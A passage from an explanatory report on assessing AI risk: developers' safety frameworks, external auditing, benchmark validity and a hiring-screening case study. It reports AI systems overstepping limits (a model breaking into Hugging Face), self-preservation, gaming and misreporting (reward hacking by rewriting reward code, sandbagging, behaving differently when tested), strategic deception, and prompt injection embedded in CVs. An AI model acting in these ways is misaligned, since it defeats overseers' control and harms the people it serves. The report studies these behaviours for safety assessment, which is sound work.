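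These threats require different evidence. For misuse, assessors need to know how much a determined person could achieve with the model's help. For accidents, they need to know how often the model fails in ordinary work. To assess the model's own behaviour, they need to know what it can do, what it tends to do, and whether that changes when no one is watching. This last kind of evidence is hard to trust because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

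The boundary between an accident and harmful behaviour isn't always clear. An agent that hides invoices might be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, or it might have filed them badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers sabotage by AI systems, whether deliberate or inadvertent.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Some industries require a developer to set out its reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Its four components are scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In the fraud example, the scope might be one model sold through one online service. The objective is to keep extra losses below $500,000, and the argument is that safeguards will keep nine in ten gangs from getting useful help. The evidence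 would include tests of the safeguards and reports from banks.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, safety cases for frontier AI typically use three types of argument: the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment). Inability arguments are the simplest, but they stop working as models become more capable. Anthropic expects its own safety case for sabotage to rely heavily on the limits of its models' abilities at first, and later to need monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and evidence about how they tend to behave.

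In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

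### How developers use threat models in 2026

#### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets four main thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make known types of these weapons. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new types. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences.

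The fourth is about automated research. Models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

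Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must list the threat models and the criteria for choosing them, present the evidence about each AI model's capabilities and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

Crossing a capability threshold used to have a more definite consequence. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safeguards for each capability level. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, it replaced these commitments with plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which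 it doesn't promise to follow on its own.

Anthropic's reason resembles the problem of gangs switching to a rival model. If one careful developer pauses and the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace. That may be true, but this reasoning makes the assessment less binding, since Anthropic can find that a risk is high and still go ahead because its own contribution is small. To limit this, the policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained.

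#### OpenAI

OpenAI uses two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a short list of dangerous capabilities, with thresholds called High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI divides most of these into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is in the second tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is in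 the third tier if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself with the right equipment.

OpenAI describes its routine tests as measuring "proxies" for these tiers, so, as with the call centre's retention label, the question is how well they track what they stand for. A low result can help rule out that a model has reached a tier. Because a high result doesn't establish that the model has reached it, OpenAI then looks for other evidence, such as expert testing. It treats a one-time test as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to get results from the model. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so it is hard for an outsider to predict.

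The two documents also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A threat could therefore qualify under one document and not the other, though OpenAI explains that legal definitions may differ from its own. The invented gangs' $2.8 million a year falls far short of both thresholds. A Meta framework, however, lists widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud among its catastrophic outcomes.

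On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding required stronger safeguards.

#### Google DeepMind and the EU code

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined a version in which they covered cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and the reasoning ability a model would need to evade monitoring. The company linked its levels to standards for protecting models from theft and explained some of the links. For example, a thief who stole a model that could speed up AI research might use it to build more powerful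 ones. The company regarded its levels for models with goals of their own as exploratory, so it set no criteria for accepting the risks from such models.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk. OpenAI, for example, develops scenarios for each risk and estimates probability and severity for three of its four risk categories. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, from which a later auditor could tell when to reopen the decision.

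California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own commitments. A developer that promises only to "consider" a safeguard would be hard to fine for leaving it out.

### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

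The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Overall, it would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

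The fraud example depends on several of the steps where companies were weakest. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so none could derive a threshold from it as the developer in that example did. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing skills. No company set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that succeed. Among the measures for treating risks, companies scored worst on processes for preventing loss of control, with a median of 6 per cent.

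The ratings cover what companies promise in one document, which can differ from what they do. A company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The researchers acknowledge both problems and call their standard aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the 2026 changes.

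A company can easily change a threshold, as xAI's case shows. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI published a draft safety framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them. The paper doesn't establish why xAI removed them.

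### Checking developers from outside

Developers choose which threats to assess, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The auditors would look at four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the company as a whole, because unreleased models can also cause harm and test results are of little use if managers ignore them.

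Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they get more access, rely less on the company's word and take a broader view of its risks. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

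In the fraud example, a first-level auditor might check the exercise with the accountants. A second-level auditor might also interview staff and read internal records to find out whether managers set the $500,000 limit before or after seeing the result.

The proposal also deals with how quickly AI systems change. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer held. New York's annual hiring audits have no such condition. But there are few qualified auditors, and a company that pays its auditor can pressure the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and a body to oversee auditors.

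### Threats that nobody listed

The main objection to threat-model-based assessment is that it covers only the threats someone thought to list. Gaikwad calls one form of this problem the "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the people a threat model accounts for and the people who actually use or encounter the system. A developer's team decides which harms to test, and its choices reflect the languages, laws and institutions it knows. Automated tools can work through that list faster and more cheaply than people can, but they can't detect what is missing from it.

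Medicine has had the same problem. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the trials provided little evidence of how the drugs would affect them. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

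Gaikwad looked for a gap in AI safety tests by giving a small open model 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language test. The model received each request in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second model judged whether each response was safe. Gaikwad dropped 25 requests about copyright, which turned out to test whether the model could write song lyrics in each language. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe responses in English and five to eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 across the five translations.

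Gaikwad's significance test treats the five translations of a request as unrelated, which overstates the evidence. The difference is still visible when individual languages are compared with English. There were eight unsafe responses in Swahili and none in English, a gap that chance alone would produce about three times in a thousand. The cause is less certain, because no native speaker checked the judging model's labels and some of the difference could come from poor translation. Gaikwad presents the result as proof that a gap exists but does not claim to measure it precisely.

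The experiment also tests a narrower claim than the objection makes. Every request was already on HarmBench's list, so the results show that a developer can miss known harms by testing in only one language. They don't show how many kinds of harm the list leaves out. UbuntuGuard, a test that Gaikwad cites, comes closer to addressing this because its developers started from queries by 155 African experts. The developers found that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

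#### Can developers find the missing threats?

Developers can ask testers to look for anything dangerous without giving them a list of threats. Open-ended testing can turn up a threat that no one had considered, although testers still tend to find the failures their background has prepared them to notice. In the SaferAI ratings, no company scored above 10 per cent for committing to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Some companies may do this work without committing to it. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing in research it published in 2022.

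Another reply is that developers learn from incidents and add what they missed. Gaikwad accepts that this helps. A 2023 study got harmful responses from GPT-4 in 79 per cent of attempts, a far higher rate than in the new experiment, though the models and methods differ. But incident databases rely mainly on English-language news, so they also under-represent people outside the English-speaking world. And for a catastrophic threat, the first incident may come too late to learn from.

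Threat-model-based assessment can also fail when a developer identifies a threat but misjudges how close it is. During recent testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's framework from May had already listed loss of control as a risk, including models that evade their developer's controls.

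In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because of the breach. It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and uses about 20 per cent more computing power, according to Constantin.

Outsiders can also review the list of threats. Anthropic has to publish its criteria for choosing them, so a reviewer can dispute an omission as well as a test result. But Anthropic requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request one. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews and treats them as an experiment for now.

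Anthropic looks for reviewers who have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. Gaikwad argues that evaluators from the places where people use the models should have permanent funding, and that every published test should come with a list of the languages, countries and uses it leaves out. An expert in dangerous capabilities could check the reasoning about every listed threat and still know little about how people in another country use the model.

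## Do safety tests measure what they are said to measure?

A carefully chosen threshold is of little use if its test measures something other than the intended property. A test of deceptiveness or harmlessness has to use a stand-in for that property, as the call centre's job score does.

### Following deceptiveness through four levels

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long dealt with. They describe four levels between a broad idea and a number. The right-hand column applies these levels to an invented test of an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. In the test, the agent buys supplies for a company, has a chance to break a spending rule, and then reports to its manager.

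| Level | What it contains | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Lies, bluffs, flattery, misleading silence |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, with observable signs | The agent's report contradicts its activity log in a way that helps it reach a goal |
| Instruments | The procedures that record those signs | 200 test runs, and a second model that grades each report |
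| Measurements | The results | 16 of 200 reports graded deceptive |

Choosing the definition takes the most judgement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines strategic deception as causing people or other models to believe something false in pursuit of an aim other than the truth. This definition excludes honest mistakes but includes bluffing at poker, which few people would worry about in a model.

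The grading model can misclassify reports even if everyone accepts the definition of deception. Suppose a check by hand shows that it catches 80 per cent of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. The correction used earlier for arrest records then gives a true rate of (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent, half the 8 per cent the grader reported. This estimate applies only to one invented purchasing job.

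People without technical training can debate whether bluffs should count, though few can debate a grader's error rates. Wallach and colleagues find that developers often go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument, without an open debate about what the concept means. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers but defined stereotypes only loosely, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one.

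### What reviews of benchmarks found

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced relevant language-model benchmarks. Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity), and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

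About an eighth of the benchmarks took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available, which can distort what they measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The articles also date from 2024 or earlier, and only 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks concerned alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend.

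Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 tested for known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers, and 33 searched for new forms of risks that people already anticipated. Five covered problems that machine learning researchers had documented but safety testers usually ignored, and two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues caution that their counts show trends and aren't exact, but the imbalance is far too large to be explained by errors in classifying the benchmarks. It supports the objection that safety assessment mostly covers threats someone has already listed.

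In 143 of the benchmarks, the model gave a single reply in isolation, although people often use models over long conversations. And 166 relied mainly on the proportion of responses that passed or failed. A failure rate of this kind says nothing about how often people make the request or how bad the result would be. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple adjustment for the first of these:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

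In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful or toxic content, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Failures were therefore estimated to be about six times as frequent for hate, at about 7 per 100,000 queries compared with about 1 for self-harm. Neither the failure rates nor these frequencies reflect severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm could matter more than many insults.

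Adding real-world data can also change what a number measures. Yu and colleagues built a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate answers in 12.5 per cent of cases. Yet the estimate of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, because the researchers assumed that it accounted for 59 per cent of use and Anthropic's for 3 per cent. The estimate could help a health agency decide where to look first, but it would be badly misleading as a comparison of how safely the two models respond.

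Ethics measures also assess models and their outputs more often than they assess how people use them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) covers 791 measures from 257 papers. About 57 per cent assessed the model and 43 per cent its output, but only 25 per cent assessed how users interact with that output.

### From answers to actions

Many safety tests aim to measure a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. They often use a questionnaire that describes a situation and asks the model to choose an action. TrustLLM, a widely cited example, asks a model to imagine that it is a babysitter and to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

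*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a language model's answers to questionnaires reveal little about the safety of AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, gives it memory and turns its text into actions. Inferring an agent's safety from a questionnaire requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that the model's answers match what it would do in real situations with a scaffold. The second, situation-generalisation, is that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the other relevant ones.

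One example compares a questionnaire with deployment for a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would do so. A deployed agent might instead see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, office gossip and an email announcing a software update. It would have to work out that the update meant its own replacement, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself. It could also act in many small steps, see the result of each, and use its memory to adjust a plan.

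The most direct evidence against scaffold-generalisation comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests when run as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Some of the other evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is weaker because it concerns ability. For example, a scaffold raised one model's success rate at an arithmetic game from about 7 to 74 per cent. This shows how much a scaffold can change performance, but it doesn't show that a scaffold can make a model less honest.

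Questionnaires also have a reliability problem. Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different predictions of what it would do in the same situation, at least one of them is wrong.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. A tester could try to settle it for a particular questionnaire by giving the same models both the questions and matching agent tasks, much as psychologists check whether people who score high on extraversion behave that way in life. Without such a check, a good score is evidence only about a model's answers. If models with worse answers also behaved worse as agents, the questionnaire would be useful for ranking them, even if it misjudged how often they behave badly.

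Testing agents directly avoids part of this problem, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of test runs and behaves well in all of them, but breaks a rule in 5 per cent of the rest. The test would show a violation rate of 2 per cent, while the rate in deployment, where there are no tests to recognise, would be 5 per cent. Running ten times as many trials would make the 2 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5 per cent.

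### Faults in the software that scores a test

A sound test can still produce a wrong number if there is a fault in its software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, report faults they found in their own work. They were checking the validity of five safety benchmarks, using two small open models and 200 questions from each benchmark. They edited the questions, on the theory that a new format or wording shouldn't change a model's score much, but a change of substance should. They summarised the results as a ratio:

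ratio = change in score from editing the substance / change in score from editing the format or wording

The ratio's denominator was the larger of the format and wording changes, with a minimum of 0.01. A high ratio suggests that the score responds to substance.

One model preferred the stereotyped sentence in nearly every pair on CrowS-Pairs, but its score of 0.99 looked like almost perfect fairness because the software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the software could read only 44 per cent of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. An edit could therefore change the score by changing how many answers the software could read.

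Li and colleagues introduced another fault while fixing an earlier one. To score ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, their program looked for two particular answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither appeared, so the program defaulted to the more common category. As a result, edits to format and wording did not change the score, while edits to substance changed it by 0.2 because they changed the correct answers. The ratio would be 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which looks impressive even though the scores on most questions did not depend on the model's output. They noticed the fault only because they inspected the underlying probabilities.

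The ratio can mislead even when the software works. BBQ, a test for social bias, is designed so that a fair model gives the same answer when the question refers to a different group. One model's score didn't change, which gives a ratio of zero. That could mean that the model was perfectly fair or that the benchmark was broken. The model also got only 34 per cent of these three-option questions right, about what it would get by guessing, so it may not have understood them.

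None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark reached the audit's highest status. None could have, because the team hadn't fully implemented the six checks required for it, so the result doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad. The study shows that a score can look believable despite serious faults, but one team's experience can't show how common such faults are. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a broader search, in which researchers checked cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault, making 120 checks in all. They recorded whether a fault was present separately from how much it changed the scores, which is sensible because a harmless fault may be more common than one that reverses a result.

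Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of the faults they found, including each wrong number and how much the fix changed it. A regulator who saw only the final CrowS-Pairs score would have no reason to ask which sentence counted as correct.

### How good is the evidence for loss of control?

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of them rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They called the evidence speculative if any rating was insufficient, weak if most were cautionary, and strong if most were reasonable.

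In the table, "plausible" means that the evidence supports the property, and "implausible" means that the evidence counts against it. Neither word is an estimate of probability. The last column shows how the judgement would change with stricter or more lenient raters.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for and against | Judgement | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
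| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 and 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that fitted training but not later use | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward used for training | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
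| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve an aim | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

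No study received a reasonable rating for external validity. The agency studies showed models completing programming and other technical tasks, which are quite different from running a weapons project. The two replication studies reached opposite conclusions, and neither tested the whole process, from acquiring resources to avoiding detection. In the only study of goal misgeneralisation, the models' behaviour may have been merely erratic. The persuasion studies took place in controlled settings with cooperative people.

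In one of the reward-hacking experiments, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. In less than 1 per cent of later trials, the models rewrote the code that determined their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against cheating didn't eliminate this. The experiment shows that models can progress from minor cheating to serious cheating, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

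The self-preservation studies used contrived emergencies. In one, a harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving the puzzle it was given. Most of the deception studies told or strongly encouraged the model to pursue a goal that made deception useful. These studies are much better evidence that models can deceive than that models would do so unprompted.

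Researchers testing for situational awareness struggled to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its memory of published test questions. The negative judgement may also be out of date, because the studies covered models released up to mid-2025. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) reports direct evidence that frontier models can notice when they are being evaluated.

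The rows of the table are not independent, because some of the 19 studies count in more than one row and together they supplied 25 of these assessments. For example, both studies of self-preservation also count as evidence for strategic deception, so a flaw in either study would weaken both judgements. Uuk and colleagues also chose influential studies, which may over-represent alarming results, since researchers tend to pay more attention to those than to null results.

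A risk may be large even when the evidence for it is weak. Some tests can't be made realistic without creating the danger they are meant to detect. For example, nobody could responsibly let a model try to spread across the real internet. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators against demanding the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for simpler risks.

### When is an imperfect test good enough?

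A test with poor validity can still refute a sweeping claim. If a developer says its model never deceives users, one clear case of deception disproves the claim, even in an artificial scenario, as long as nobody told the model to deceive.

A safety test that finds no deception can only put an upper limit on how often the model deceives. If a model deceives at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no deception in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 200 clean runs, a tester can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million similar jobs would produce about 15,000 deceptions. The limit applies to real jobs only if they resemble the test and the model behaves the same way in both.

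Tests of ability can rule out some dangers. If a model can't rent a server even with good tools and step-by-step help, it is very unlikely to be able to copy itself onto one unaided. This inference fails if the model would have succeeded with a better scaffold, or if it was "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly.

Developers can also allow for a test's errors by building a margin into the threshold. Yu and colleagues recommend this by analogy with engineers, who make structures stronger than the expected load requires. A margin works when the size and direction of the error are roughly known. If better tools could at most triple a model's score, a developer can act when the score reaches a third of the dangerous level. But the right margin may be larger than it seems. In one set of machine learning tasks cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a new scaffold raised the share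 of solutions that beat the median human from 13.6 to 59.1 per cent, more than a fourfold increase.

A safety margin doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. With the faulty CrowS-Pairs score, a developer who cautiously required 0.95 instead of 0.80 would have selected a model that stereotyped more. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour may be zero, and multiplying that by any safety factor still gives zero.

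Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. This is reasonable for determined attackers, who can keep trying new methods, but not for ordinary use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of the hateful requests in the benchmark, but the estimated frequency of such failures was only 7 per 100,000 real queries.

Another defence of current tests is that several weak ones can support each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says this requires both convergent validity (tests of the same property agree) and discriminant validity (their scores don't closely track a different property). Research cited by Uuk and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities, so these benchmarks may lack discriminant validity. A model could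 then appear to become safer when it had only become more capable.

Agreement between tests is also less informative when they share a weakness. Suppose each test's error has a shared part with variance *S* and a separate, independent part with variance *E*. For the average of *k* tests,

error variance = S + E/k

Suppose the error shared by all the tests has a variance *S* of 1, and the error specific to each test has a variance *E* of 1. A single test then has an error variance of 2, the average of seven tests has 1.14, and the average of a thousand still has slightly more than 1. Seven deception experiments that all steer the model towards deceiving could therefore produce very similar results and still be weak evidence of how it behaves unprompted. An assessor would learn more by combining one of them with a test that doesn't steer the model and a review of incidents from actual use.

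### Oversight that also checks its tests

Gasser and colleagues doubt that better benchmarks can solve the problem for long. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they will be assessed work towards the measure instead of its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately when they wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI models can also adapt to tests, without anyone telling them to.

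A model adapts to a safety test only if its developer trains on the test or something like it, or uses the scores to choose between versions. Running the test doesn't change the model's weights, so it is an overstatement to say that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. Developers can keep some tests informative for longer by keeping them secret and not using them to train or choose models, although test questions do leak. OpenAI disclosed that several benchmarks had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

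Gasser and colleagues propose that regulators supervise the tests as well as the models, instead of relying mainly on benchmarks. They call this reflexive oversight. The rules would specify who reviews a system, what counts as evidence of harm and who can raise a concern, rather than just set a target score. Regulators would also keep several measures separate instead of combining them into one number, since a model can become safer in one respect and worse in another.

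Under one proposal, when a benchmark stops working, the regulator would investigate why before replacing it. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, and gains that don't show up in real use. Every major evaluation framework would expire after a set period unless someone showed that it still measured what it should. Independent reviewers with different incentives would carry out these checks.

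A sunset clause could backfire if a test expired and nothing replaced it. If the legal requirement lapsed too, developers would face fewer checks just when regulators had the least information. The rules would need to cover the gap, for example by requiring developers to provide other evidence before releasing a new model. Keeping several measures also means someone has to decide what to do when they conflict.

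The hardest part would be showing that a test still works. To check a test for deceptiveness, a regulator would have to compare its results with what models do in real use, but Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report that found methods for monitoring deployed systems still immature.

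## What does each approach find, and what does it miss?

Suppose the call centre replaces its old job score with a language model that ranks all 20,000 applications. The vendor adapted a general-purpose model by training it on the company's past hiring decisions. Recruiters are meant to treat the ranking as advice, but they have time to read only 5,000 applications. The company hires one team for a measurement audit and another for a threat-model assessment.

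### One ranking system, two assessments

The measurement auditors start with the system's purpose. The company wants people who will do the job well, but the label records which applicants recruiters chose, so the model can learn any reluctance the recruiters had to hire people with career gaps.

The auditors can't compare the ranking with the job performance of people the company rejected. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* partly solves this by generating a CV with exactly the qualifications a job required, then removing some of these or adding preferred ones to make weaker and stronger versions. A valid system should favour the stronger version and treat reworded copies as equal. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the stronger CV in 96 per cent of pairs. But this is a minimum standard, because real applicants rarely have all of a rival's qualifications and more. A model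 could pass this test and still undervalue people with career gaps.

The auditors then submit the same applications in a different order and format. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found that when a model compared two CVs, its choice depended on which came first. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail judgements did. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested small open models and found that being better at recognising qualifications didn't make a system more stable when only a CV's presentation changed.

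Finally, the auditors read the decision logs and find that no recruiter has opened an application ranked below 5,000 in the past three months. The ranking was meant as advice, but it now works as an automatic rejection for three quarters of applicants.

The threat assessors start by listing who might attack or misuse the system: applicants who want an interview, a recruiter who wants to help a friend, criminals who want personal data, and a vendor employee who can alter the model. They find that the vendor stores old applications behind a shared password and can't show that the running model is the version it approved.

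They also test whether applicants and recruiters can give the model instructions. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, setting clear permission rules and separating CV text from instructions could cut compliance with unauthorised insiders' requests from about 65 per cent to 1 per cent. Compliance with instructions embedded in CVs fell from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent. If 400 of the call centre's applicants embedded instructions in their CVs, the number who succeeded would fall from about 384 to fewer than 24. But the protection varied between models, and real applicants could adapt to it.

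| Fault | Found by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions used as the label | Measurement audit | The label doesn't match the purpose, but nobody has attacked anything. |
| Unstable ranks | Measurement audit | Repeated scoring exposes them. |
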